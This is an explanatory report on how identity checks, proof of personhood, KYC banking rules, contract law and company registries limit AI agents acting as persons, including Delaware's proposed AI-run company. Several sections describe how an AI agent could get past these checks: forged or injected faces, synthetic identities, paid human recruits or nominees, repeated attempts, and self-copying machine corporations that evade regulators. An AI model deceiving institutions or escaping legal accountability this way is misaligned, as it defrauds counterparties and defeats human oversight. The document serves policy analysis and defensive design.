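# Identity checks and proof of personhood as barriers to AI acting as a person

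## What identity checks establish and how they work

An identity check is a test that someone must pass before a bank, company registry, website or public office will let them proceed. Examples include picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs and being interviewed at a passport counter. Most of these tests were designed to stop human fraudsters and simple scripts, because no software could pass for a person at the time. AI systems now write, speak and appear on video much as people do. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using software, accounts and payments, can also fill in the application form. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that the danger comes from AI-run accounts becoming both harder to tell from human ones and cheaper to run.

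*AI Identity* (2026) states that an AI agent has no legal personhood and gets its identity by delegation from a human or an organisation. An agent that opens a bank account or signs a lease must therefore either act openly for a person or company or pass as one. How often identity checks stop an AI from passing as a person depends first on what each check can establish.

### Five questions

The word "identity" runs together at least five questions, and a check that settles one of them can leave the other four open.

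The most basic question is whether the applicant is human. A separate question is whether that person has already enrolled, since one person can open a thousand accounts. Repeat enrollment matters when a system allots something per person, such as a vote or a benefit. In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence by running many identities that look independent. Software makes such attacks easy. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which covers AI agents on blockchains, notes that an operator can duplicate an agent at almost no cost. The methods that tie a human account to one body or one circle of acquaintances do not work for agents.

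Some checks must also establish which legal person is applying. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) separates identity, the attributes that tell one person from another, from personhood, which is being a real human. An online assembly that gives each member one vote needs proof of personhood but not names. A bank needs the applicant's name and, for a company, also the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) draws a similar distinction for services that deal with both people and AI agents: a pseudonymous human may be enough for one use, while a regulated transaction may call for strong identity.

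Confirming a person's name does not show that the person is present and in control of the account now. The account may have a different operator the day after that person opens it.

Finally, someone has to be responsible for repaying the loan, honouring the contract or appearing in court. This responsibility is more legal than technical, but it depends on identity checks because a court can only pursue a real person or company whose name someone has recorded.

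### What the main checks reach

The table shows what each common check can establish when it works as its designers intended.

| Check | Human? | Not already enrolled? | Which legal person? | Present and in control now? | Who answers later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Weakly | No | No | Weakly, at that moment | No |
| Phone or card number | Indirectly | Weakly | Through the issuer's records | Control of the phone or card only | Through the issuer's records |
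| Document plus selfie | Yes | Only with a search for duplicates | Yes | Yes, at that moment | Gives a name to pursue |
| Database match | No | Only for repeats of the same data | Shows that the record exists | No | Gives a name, perhaps the wrong one |
| Biometric proof of personhood | Yes | Yes | No | At enrolment | No |
| Appearance in person | Yes | With a stored biometric, or within one event | If the applicant brings documents | Yes, at that moment | If the applicant brings documents |

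A CAPTCHA is an online puzzle or behavioural test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Early versions showed distorted letters that programs could not read, and related tests look for browsing patterns unlike a person's. Adler and colleagues judged that such tests become less effective as AI improves. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would not show that each account belongs to a different person, because one person can solve fifty of them and open fifty accounts.

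A code sent by text message shows that the applicant can read messages sent to a certain number, but little else. Virtual numbers are easy to get, and Adler and colleagues concluded that neither phone numbers nor email addresses are scarce enough to prove that two users are two people. Ford similarly rules out phone and card numbers as a basis for voting, because people with more money can get more of them. A phone number's value as evidence comes mostly from checks made by the network operator. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the current US federal standard, accepts a phone account as modest evidence of identity because the operator can reasonably be expected to have followed a formal procedure when it opened the account. Much identity checking similarly relies on a check that another institution made years earlier.

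Checking a document and a selfie establishes more than the other remote checks do. Software or a trained employee inspects a picture of the passport or driving licence for signs of forgery and compares its portrait with the applicant's face. A liveness check then tests whether the face belongs to a live person present at that moment. These steps don't reveal whether the applicant has already enrolled under another name unless the provider also searches the faces it already holds.

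A database match compares the applicant's name, birth date and government number with the records of the issuer, such as a motor vehicle department, or of another regulated source. A match proves that the record exists, but not who entered the details. Temoshok and colleagues therefore do not count knowledge of a Social Security number as evidence of identity, and forbid providers from verifying applicants by quizzing them on personal facts.

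Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real human who holds no other account in the same system. Biometric systems take a scan, such as a face or iris scan, and compare it with those of everyone already enrolled. They don't need to know the person's name. After enrolment, the account can pass to someone else unless the system scans the user again and checks for a match.

In-person checks work because each person has one body, which can be in only one place at a time. Ford's "pseudonym parties" use this fact to give each person one anonymous digital token. People gather in a closed space before a deadline, the organisers shut the entrances, and each attendee receives a token on the way out. Events in different cities have to run simultaneously so that nobody can collect two tokens. This shows that each token went to a different human, without recording anyone's name.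 Passport counters also use in-person appearance, but to link a name to a face.

### Identity proofing and the US assurance levels

Identity proofing ties an applicant to a legal name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the fourth revision of its guidelines, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025 after nearly 6,000 public comments. It was the first major revision since 2017. The guidelines are written for federal agencies and the firms that check identities for them, but other organisations can choose to adopt them. Separate know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require banks to establish who their customers are.

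In the volume on proofing, Temoshok and colleagues define a "person" as a natural person only, which excludes organisations and software. They divide proofing into three steps. In *resolution*, the provider collects documents and details such as name, birth date, address and a government number, until it has enough to single out one individual in the population it serves. In *validation*, it confirms that the document is genuine and that the details match an authoritative record. In *verification*, it confirms that the applicant is the person the issuer gave the document to. The provider then opens an account and sends a notice to an address it has validated, so that if a stranger has used someone's name, that person can object.

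Different frauds should fail at different steps. A stolen passport is genuine and its details are correct, so it passes validation, and only verification can catch the thief. A forged licence in the name of an invented person should fail at validation, when the provider looks for a matching record and finds none.

The standard grades the outcome of proofing by identity assurance level (IAL). Below the lowest level, a service may skip proofing and admit people under pseudonyms. IAL1 requires one piece of evidence, a comparison of the applicant's details with records, and some sign that the applicant controls the evidence. Applicants can show control by returning a code sent to a phone number on record, and a face comparison is optional. The previous edition required no proofing at IAL1, so the label in older documents doesn't imply that anyone's identity was checked.

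IAL2 requires stronger evidence. The applicant must present either two documents or accounts, at least one of which has a photograph or other biometric and comes from an issuer under public oversight, or a single credential with a digital signature that the provider can verify. The applicant can complete the process remotely, without dealing with an employee. IAL2 does not always require a check of the applicant's face, since the standard also allows verification by a code mailed to a confirmed postal address.

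Only IAL3 requires every applicant to appear in person. The applicant comes to a site that the provider controls, and a trained agent attends, either in the room or by video through a kiosk. The agent checks the face or fingers for foreign material such as putty or glue, and the provider keeps a biometric sample. Up to IAL2, an applicant can meet every requirement by exchanging data (images, numbers and codes). The applicant may still have appeared in person earlier, to get an identity document, since one condition for the strongest class of document is that its issuer met the holder in an attended session.

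### How a check can fail to stop an AI

Imitation is the most familiar way past a check. The AI solves a puzzle meant for humans or supplies a particular person's face or voice. An attacker can present the forgery to the camera or, in an injection attack, insert it into the data after the point of capture. Temoshok and colleagues concede that all types of remote proofing are in some way vulnerable to injected or forged media. A synthetic identity, by contrast, is an invented person, usually assembled from some real and some made-up data. It succeeds when the papers and records look consistent, although the person they describe does not exist.

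A recruited human can use a genuine document to pass an identity check on behalf of someone else, who then controls the account. Everything the check tests is accurate in this case. Some recruits do not realize they are doing this. The standard's list of threats includes an applicant who hands identity documents to an attacker posing as an employer, and its remedies include training staff to notice distress and sending the notice of proofing. Neither remedy does much to stop a willing recruit from selling the finished account, and the list does not include that case.

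In open delegation, a verified person authorises an AI agent to act in that person's name. Nobody is deceived, but it must still be settled who is responsible for what the agent does. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, describes one way to make this traceable. Each action carries a cryptographic signature that an investigator can follow back through the chain of delegation to a human principal, without having to decide whether "the same" AI was acting throughout. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) similarly proposes tying an agent's credentials to identifiers that a human already has, such as biometrics and government documents.

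A person's face stays much the same between enrolment and use, but a change of configuration can alter how an agent behaves after someone has approved it, as *AI Identity* points out. Standards for agents that arrive from outside an organisation are also at an early stage. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes to work out how systems can distinguish agents from humans and link an agent's actions to a specific user. Its first project covers agents inside enterprises, not external agents from untrusted sources, the kind a bank or public registry would meet.

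The remaining possibility is that an AI agent can reach its goal through a service that requires no proof of identity, in which case it doesn't need to deceive anyone.

Only imitation and synthetic identities cause a check to wrongly confirm that a real person is present. Better document scanners and liveness tests help against those two but not against the other three. Even a perfect liveness test would let through an AI whose operator had paid someone to show their face.

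### False acceptance, false rejection and retries

Checks that look for forgery make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of illegitimate attempts that a check accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of legitimate attempts that it rejects. As NIST explains for biometrics, no two readings of the same face are identical, so a system needs a threshold for how closely readings must match. For a given system, a stricter threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more legitimate users. Operators usually favour strictness because a legitimate user who is rejected can try again.

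The limits that Temoshok and colleagues set for identity proofing vary widely:

| Test | Wrongly accepted, at most | Wrongly rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Face or other biometric against one claimed identity | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Automated document inspection | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Detection of spoofs shown to the sensor | under 7 in 100 | no limit given |

The rate of 1 in 10,000 describes impostors who make no effort to resemble the victim. The limit on spoofs applies to deliberate imitation. Providers must measure how often their analysis misses injected or forged media and disclose that rate on request, but the standard sets no maximum. If a system only just met the limits for documents and spoofs, and the two errors were independent, a forged document with a spoofed face would pass both tests in about 0.7% of attempts. Those attempts would still have to pass the comparison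 with official records.

Suppose a check wrongly accepts 1% of illegitimate attempts. That is a strong defence against a single attempt, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker limited to three attempts succeeds about 3% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% lowers the chance for 100 attempts to about 10%, but with 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%, so limiting retries matters as much as accuracy.

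The share of new accounts that are false depends partly on how many automated attempts are made. If a check wrongly accepts 1% of automated attempts, 100,000 attempts produce about 1,000 false accounts. If 1,000 genuine people apply over the same period and the check accepts 990 of them, slightly more than half of the new accounts are false.

Real attempts are seldom independent. The same forged licence may fail for the same reason every time, which helps the defender. But an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts, so Temoshok and colleagues advise providers not to tell applicants exactly why they failed.

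NIST generally requires a system to disable a method of logging in to an existing account after at most 100 consecutive failures. This limit balances the risk that someone guesses a six-digit code (about 1 in 10,000 over 100 guesses) against the trouble of locking out the owner. For biometrics, delays begin after five failures, or ten if the system has adequate spoof detection.

A provider cannot limit attempts at enrolment by locking an account, because a new applicant does not have one. Someone who fails can apply again under another name, and the provider has to recognise them from traces such as device characteristics or the pace of applications. The proofing standard requires some defence against automated attacks, but it only recommends those two checks. A limit on retries therefore depends on uniqueness, because the provider must be able to tell when two applications come from the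 same applicant.

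## The law on opening accounts and signing contracts

A bank in the United States can lawfully open an account for someone without ever seeing their face. The Customer Identification Program (CIP) rule has set the federal minimum since 2003. Its current text, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR, requires a bank to obtain an individual's name, date of birth, street address and identification number (a taxpayer number for a US person) before opening an account. The bank must verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after opening the account, using procedures that let it form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer".

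The bank can verify a customer's identity through documents, such as an unexpired driving licence or passport, or through "non-documentary" methods, such as comparing the customer's details with a credit bureau's records. Either method can be used alone, so a database match can satisfy the rule. This minimum is lower than the IAL2 standard for federal agencies. But the rule requires banks to plan for customers who never appear in person, and to decide in advance when they will refuse or close an account because they cannot verify the customer's identity.

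The duty requires a bank to follow procedures and form a reasonable belief about the customer's identity, so a bank can comply fully and still open an account for a person who does not exist.

Two recent changes affect where banks get evidence of a customer's identity. A briefing for lawyers from UNC School of Law (2026) lists a federal order that lets banks collect a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of the customer. In September 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and four other agencies explained how banks may use mobile driving licences and other government-issued digital credentials under the CIP rule (OCC, *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering*, 2026). A mobile licence carries the issuing state's digital signature, which makes it much harder to forge than a photograph of a plastic card but doesn't stop the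 holder from lending out the phone.

### The international standard and the EU regulation

Most countries model their KYC rules on the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. Its standard on customer due diligence requires banks to identify each customer, verify the identity against reliable, independent documents or data, and find the beneficial owner. If someone else claims to act for the customer, the bank must also identify that person and confirm their authority.

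From July 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will apply a single version of these duties directly in every member state. Article 22, *Identification and verification of the identity of customers and beneficial owners* (2024), requires more data than the US rule, including an individual's place of birth and all nationalities. It covers the customer, anyone claiming to act for the customer, and the natural persons who stand to benefit from the transaction. Article 23, *Timing of the verification of the customer and beneficial owner identity* (2024), requires verification before the business relationship begins, whereas the US rule allows it afterwards.

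| | FATF standard | US rules | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must the bank verify? | Before or during the start of the relationship, with exceptions | Within a reasonable time after opening | Before the relationship starts, with exceptions |
| Must it identify someone acting for the customer? | Yes | Not as a general rule | Yes |
| Where does a company's ownership chain end? | A natural person, or failing that a senior manager | Individuals with 25% or more, plus one who manages or controls the company | A natural person, or failing that the senior managers |
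| Must the customer appear in person? | No | No | No |

### Why the ownership chain ends in a natural person

One company can own another, and a third can own both, so a bank that stopped at the first corporate name would learn little about who controls the money. All three regimes therefore define the beneficial owner as a natural person. The definition also assumes that punishment can deter the owner. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network points out in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025) that criminal penalties deter people because they fear prison, and that an AI agent has no comparable reason to care.

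A company run day to day by an AI still has a beneficial owner if a human holds the shares. A company that no human really owns or controls is a harder case, and the EU rule has a fallback for it. Once a bank has exhausted all possible means of finding a beneficial owner, it must record that it found none, then identify the company's senior managers and verify their identities. The bank will then have a human name on file, but that person may have no control over the company. US banks similarly record an individual with significant responsibility for managing the company.

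So the chain guarantees that somebody's name is on file, but it is weaker evidence that this person makes the decisions. Knobel observes that an AI agent could hire a nominee to appear on its behalf, in which case a human would be involved "even if only nominally".

US regulators have reduced how often banks must check who owns their corporate customers. According to Sidley's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions*, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, exempted banks in February 2026 from identifying and verifying beneficial owners at every new account opening, and has since proposed making the exemption permanent. The eCFR text on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes still requires them to keep ownership information up to date on a risk basis. But if a company changes hands between opening two accounts, the change could go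 unnoticed for longer than before.

### When an AI agent fills in the forms

The CIP rule does not ban software from completing an application. An AI agent cannot be the customer, because it has no date of birth or taxpayer number and is not a legal entity with articles of incorporation. If the agent enters a real person's details with that person's consent, the bank must verify the person.

Older US guidance on human representatives supports the same conclusion. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* treats someone who opens an account under a power of attorney for a competent adult as an agent, so the named owner is the customer. If the owner lacks legal capacity, the person holding the power of attorney is the customer instead. Under the rule's own definitions, an individual who opens an account for a group that is not a legal person,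 such as a civic club, is also the customer. Applied to AI, this reasoning would make a human the customer however the bank described the arrangement. But no agency wrote these provisions with software in mind, and a court might not extend them to it.

European law is more open to interpretation, because banks must also identify "any person purporting to act on behalf of the customer". Article 22 lists the data to collect for natural persons, legal entities, trustees and other organisations with legal capacity, but an AI agent is none of these. A bank could treat the agent as the customer's tool and identify nobody else. Or it could decide that the agent's operator, perhaps a technology company, is acting for the customer and must be identified. The phrase is unclear even when applied to humans, and AMAFI, a French association of financial market firms, has asked for clarification.

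AMAFI made that request in response to AMLA's *Consultation Paper on Draft RTS under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), in which the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority proposed detailed standards for due diligence. The draft's closest analogy to an AI agent is a child with no passport. AMLA would let a bank accept other evidence of the child's identity, partly because the bank must also identify and verify the parent or guardian who represents the child. An AI agent reverses this arrangement, because the bank can identify the party being represented but not the agent representing it.

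Guidance on AI from US bank regulators mostly concerns the banks' own systems. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining how banks use "super intelligence", its term for AI, in lending, payments, fraud detection and other business. It covers human oversight, vendors and the classification of agents by risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The framework also does not cover what a bank should do when the applicant's side of the conversation is automated.

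Industry has proposed its own answer, called "know your agent". In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov argued in December 2025 that banks should verify an agent's origin and ownership, define what the customer has authorised it to do, and monitor it afterwards. Gorelov thinks existing anti-money-laundering law might already require banks to link each agent to a verified customer. By September 2026, banks and card networks were racing to build such checks, according to *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026). The checks address cases where a customer openly delegates to an agent, but a bank has no reason to run them when an agent poses as its human user.

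### Contracts made by software

Most contracts need no identity check. A shop does not have to know who is buying, and two businesses can make a contract by email without checking each other's identification. Employment is an exception in the United States, where employers must examine a new hire's identity and work-authorisation documents. Landlords and lenders also often ask for identification, because a statute requires it or to protect themselves.

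American law settled early that software can form a contract. Every state except New York has enacted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without an individual's review. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form a contract. The Massachusetts General Court enacted the same wording in *Automated transactions; contracts*.

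A program may have no intention of its own, but according to the drafters' comment, the intention a contract requires comes from the people who programmed and used the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment counts the acts of an electronic agent as acts of the person using it. If a company's computer issues a purchase order when stocks run low, the company has placed the order.

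This reasoning fits a stock-control program better than a system that negotiates. In a 1999 comment, the drafters described electronic agents as tools confined to preset programming, but said AI might let later ones act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adjust.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed such systems directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. The model law becomes binding only where a state enacts it. It covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", so an AI model whose output varies from one run to the next falls within it. The text and guide published by UNCITRAL (2025) work through four connected rules:

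- Under Article 5, a court may not deny a contract validity solely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it.
- Article 7 attributes the system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed. Failing that, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
- Article 8 limits the effect of surprises. The other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.
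- Article 10 prevents a party from escaping a legal duty merely by pointing out that it used an automated system.

If a buyer's AI agent agrees to pay a hundred times the market price for steel, Article 7 attributes the offer to the buyer, however unexpected it was. But under Article 8, the seller cannot enforce that price if the buyer could not reasonably have foreseen it and the seller should have realised this. If the price were 10% above the market price, the buyer would probably be bound by the deal.

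A court would identify the user by looking at factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the particular transaction. The UNCITRAL guide states explicitly that automated systems are tools without legal personality, and the drafters avoided the word "decision" for what such systems do. An AI can therefore carry out every step of forming a contract without becoming a party to it.

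Attribution in this sense separates the system from the people behind it but does not identify which person that is. The guide distinguishes it from authentication, which is proof that a message came from a particular source. UETA likewise lets a party prove attribution "in any manner", including by security records, but that usually happens after a dispute has begun. Contract law thus postpones the identification that banking law requires at the start, and a party that accepts an unknown counterparty bears the risk of being unable to collect payment later.

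Parties can reduce that risk by agreeing on attribution in advance. The European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, is drafting standard wording for business deals. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have circulated a working draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

An agent with no user is much harder for the law to deal with. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper proposes giving some such systems a limited legal status, so that a court could seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. It cites maritime law as a precedent, under which a claimant can sue a ship itself when the owner is out of reach. Current law does not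 allow an agent to be sued in this way. Under Article 7, a court would look for whoever deployed or profited from the agent, and if it found nobody, the other party would have no one to enforce the contract against.

### Acts that require someone to appear

A smaller group of legal acts requires a person to appear before an official or witness. UETA made electronic signatures valid for notarised documents but did not change notaries' other duties. In the drafters' example, a buyer sends a notarised property contract by email, and the notary "must appear in the room with the Buyer" and confirm the buyer's identity.

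Virginia has let signers appear before a notary online instead of in person since 2012, and most states have followed. Under the uniform notarial statute that many of them use, the notary and signer must see and hear each other live, and the notary must keep a recording. A notary who does not know the signer can rely on a credible witness or on two different types of identity proofing. Unlike applicants at IAL3, remote signers use their own cameras, so the notary depends on the same document, data and video checks as an online bank.

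In-person requirements for other acts have loosened unevenly. Adults applying for their first US passport must still appear before an official, but since September 2024 many adults have been able to renew online. US employers in the government's E-Verify programme can inspect a new hire's documents over live video. Germany's financial regulator has accepted live video calls for identifying bank customers since 2014, but the parties to a transfer of German land, or their representatives, must still appear before a notary together. Some banks require a branch visit for certain accounts, usually as their own policy, since the US Customer Identification Program (CIP) rule does not require one.

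Even a strict rule on appearing in person may only require that some human be there. A representative with a power of attorney can often sign a deed for an absent owner. An AI agent working openly for a company could ask the company to send an employee. Software that acts for no person or company would have to recruit someone, and that person would then be on record.

### Wallets that need no identity check

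KYC rules bind institutions, so they have little effect where no institution holds the money. A self-held cryptocurrency wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys that software can generate in a moment. Nobody has to approve it, and whoever has the private key can receive and spend the funds. This is the clearest case of a financial tool that an AI agent can use without deception. The CIP rule covers accounts but not one-off services such as cashing a cheque, although separate rules apply to larger transfers.

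Holders of cryptocurrency face identity checks again when they want to convert it into bank money. An exchange that converts cryptocurrency into dollars is a money transmitter under US law and must verify its customers' identities. The European Union regulation will forbid crypto firms to keep anonymous accounts and require them to manage the risks of transfers to and from self-held wallets. For transfers above €1,000, EU transfer rules already require a firm to check whether its customer controls the self-held wallet at the other end.

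Stablecoins, which are tokens that track the value of a currency, are only partly covered by identity checks. The US GENIUS Act of 2025 requires issuers to identify their own account holders, but a token can then pass through many private wallets whose owners the issuer has never checked. The Act does require issuers to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order.

These controls identify whoever makes the conversion, who may be acting for someone else. They also matter less as more suppliers accept tokens directly. An agent that can pay for its computing in stablecoins may not need a bank account, but it would still need an account, or a human who has one, to pay a landlord who accepts only bank transfers.

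## The law on running companies and holding public office

An AI agent that cannot become a bank customer could still act through a company, which can own property, sign a lease and hold a bank account in its own name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that responsibility for what a company does leads back to identifiable humans. How reliably it does so depends on who may run a company and what the registry checks.

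### Directors and registries

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. Its rules for limited liability companies (LLCs) are looser. The owners of an LLC set most of its rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. They can run the company themselves or appoint a manager, which may be another company. Software does not count as a "person" under the statute, so it cannot formally be the manager. But the owners can agree to do whatever a program recommends without telling the registry.

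In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person aged 16 or over. Until recently the registry, Companies House, mostly recorded what applicants told it, so they could register a director who did not exist. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before taking office, and existing directors had a year to do so. The duty also covers people with significant control, broadly those who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes. Both groups can verify through a government online service, which can compare a face with an identity document, or through a regulated firm such as an accountancy practice. These checks make a synthetic identity harder to use, but they do not show who makes the company's decisions. One verified person can also be a director of many companies.

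Delaware collects much less information. An LLC's founding certificate does not have to name any member or manager, although the company must give a human contact to its registered agent, the local firm that accepts legal papers for it. The state recorded more than 180,000 new LLCs in 2020, according to *The gatekeepers who help open America to oligarchs and scammers*, an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

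Congress tried to fill this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which from January 2024 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's FinCEN. The public could not see the register, and ICIJ reported doubts that officials could spot false entries among so many. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a state still have to report, and they need not name owners who are US persons. FinCEN acted by interim rule and left the statute in place, so a later Treasury could restore the requirement without new legislation.

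A new Delaware LLC can exist without any government record of who controls it. The first checks usually come when the company applies for a federal taxpayer number, for which the IRS asks it to name a responsible individual, and when it opens a bank account.

### Could a company have no human members?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 and 2015 that American law already allows software to control a company that no human owns. One person would form an LLC as its only member, adopt an operating agreement that commits the company to follow an autonomous system, and then withdraw. The software would not become a legal person, but it alone would direct a company that remained one.

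The argument depends on whether the company survives once its last member withdraws. Under the uniform LLC act that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern read this as a default that the operating agreement can override, because the act does not list it among the rules that members cannot change. In case a court disagreed, Bayern suggested that two such companies could own each other, so that each would have a member.

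The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected in 2018 that this reading defeats the purpose of the statutes. A legislature that requires companies to dissolve when they have no members left probably did not mean to let companies without members last forever. An operating agreement is also a contract among members, and it is hard to see who could enforce it once they have all left. State law also varies. A Delaware LLC that loses its last member dissolves unless someone takes that member's place. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

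Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepted Bayern's reading and found it alarming. In the 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki predicted that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to punish is the greatest advantage. A company would also give the software an identity that hid the fact that it was software. LoPucki doubted that any one government could prevent this, because companies can move their registration abroad, jurisdictions compete for the fees, and registries seldom know who controls the companies they create. Andres Knobel wrote in ACAMS Today that secrecy jurisdictions in need of cash might let AI agents form companies directly.

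The argument about registries has since weakened in the United Kingdom and strengthened in the United States. The argument about competition between jurisdictions does not depend on Bayern being right about American law, since one permissive country would be enough.

### Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware is now considering a law that would let AI run companies openly. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, traces the idea to a 2023 paper in *Science* that found no clear legal bar to AI-run companies in several states. John Nay, who heads the company Norm Ai, co-wrote that paper. Official work began with the Delaware General Assembly's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025), which ordered a framework for testing AI agents under supervision.

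In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) defend the proposal by arguing that a legal identity gives courts a defined party to hold responsible and order to pay damages. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Stan points out that the plan's two advocates are the official who would run the programme and the founder of a firm building it.

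The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2026) would create a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would be its manager and conduct its business, and could decide when to pay out profits. The company could own property, make contracts and be sued. It would operate within a stated purpose, which could not include banking.

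An AIC must have exactly one member. The draft defines the member as an individual or a Delaware entity, but only entities can apply to join the trial, so the immediate owner would always be a company, partnership or trust. That owner must sign the AIC's filings under penalty of perjury, and only the owner can bring a lawsuit in the AIC's name.

The draft requires a human "member representative", who acts for the owner and whose contact details go to the registered agent. It does not require the representative to supervise or understand the AI, and it does not set out an identity check for the representative. It leaves any rules on how registered agents verify their contacts to the Secretary of State.

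The draft blocks Bayern's route for AICs. An AIC dissolves when it has no members, its operating agreement cannot change that rule, and one AIC cannot own another.

Owning the AIC would not by itself make the owner liable for its debts. To stay protected from claims based on its control of the AIC, the owner would have to give the company enough capital, including a minimum set by the Secretary of State. The owner would still be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. If the AI caused harm on its own initiative while pursuing that purpose, the victim might be able to claim only against the company's assets.

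Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its owner's name and contact details, its registration number, where to complain and the fact that the test is temporary. The company's name must contain "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, and its public certificate must say that an AI agent manages it, but the required disclosures do not include a plain statement that software is making the decisions. The draft also exempts participants' submitted records from Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public would see less of the state's supervision.

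Each test could last up to 24 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had yet introduced the draft bill in the legislature, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). It would need a three-fifths majority in both houses because it imposes a tax. On 26 October, James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor requesting documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

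### Argentina's non-human company

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a category of "non-human corporation" in June 2026. The bill would still require each company to have a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*.

Unlimited liability gives the promoter a strong reason to watch what the AI does, since its mistakes could cost the promoter everything they own. Delaware's draft limits what the owner can lose, which would attract more participants but weaken that incentive. Unlimited liability, however, is worth less to creditors if the promoter is poor, and a company that needs a promoter only on paper might choose someone with few assets.

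### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

By 2026, at least four US states had instead passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed the first in 2022 and Utah followed in 2024, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which traces both laws to a belief among legislators that recognising other entities would dilute human rights. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the two statutes stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI, animals, nature or inanimate objects as legal persons.

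These laws would stop an AI from suing or owning land in its own name. They have little effect on a company that an AI runs, because the company is the legal person. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, makes this point about the state bans. An Idaho court could refuse to treat the AI managing a Delaware AIC as a person and still enforce the AIC's contracts.

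A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addressed this problem more directly. It would have denied AI personhood and barred AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. It would not have covered a human director who always follows a program's advice.

California regulates liability for harm involving AI rather than AI's legal status. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The rule helps claimants only if they can find such a defendant.

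### Companies that copy themselves

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a working paper published in December 2026, makes the most detailed case against AI-run companies. It argues against granting AI systems almost any rights, human or corporate. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. Companies have gained many person-like rights over the centuries, and an AI that runs one would inherit them. Hoel (2026) points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that these include the right to spend money to influence elections.

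In the paper's main scenario, described by Markovic, thousands of "machine corporations" do business in the United States or Europe while registered in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises organisations governed by software. When a regulator acts against one, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. This is a Sybil attack in which the false identities are registered companies with the right to sue.

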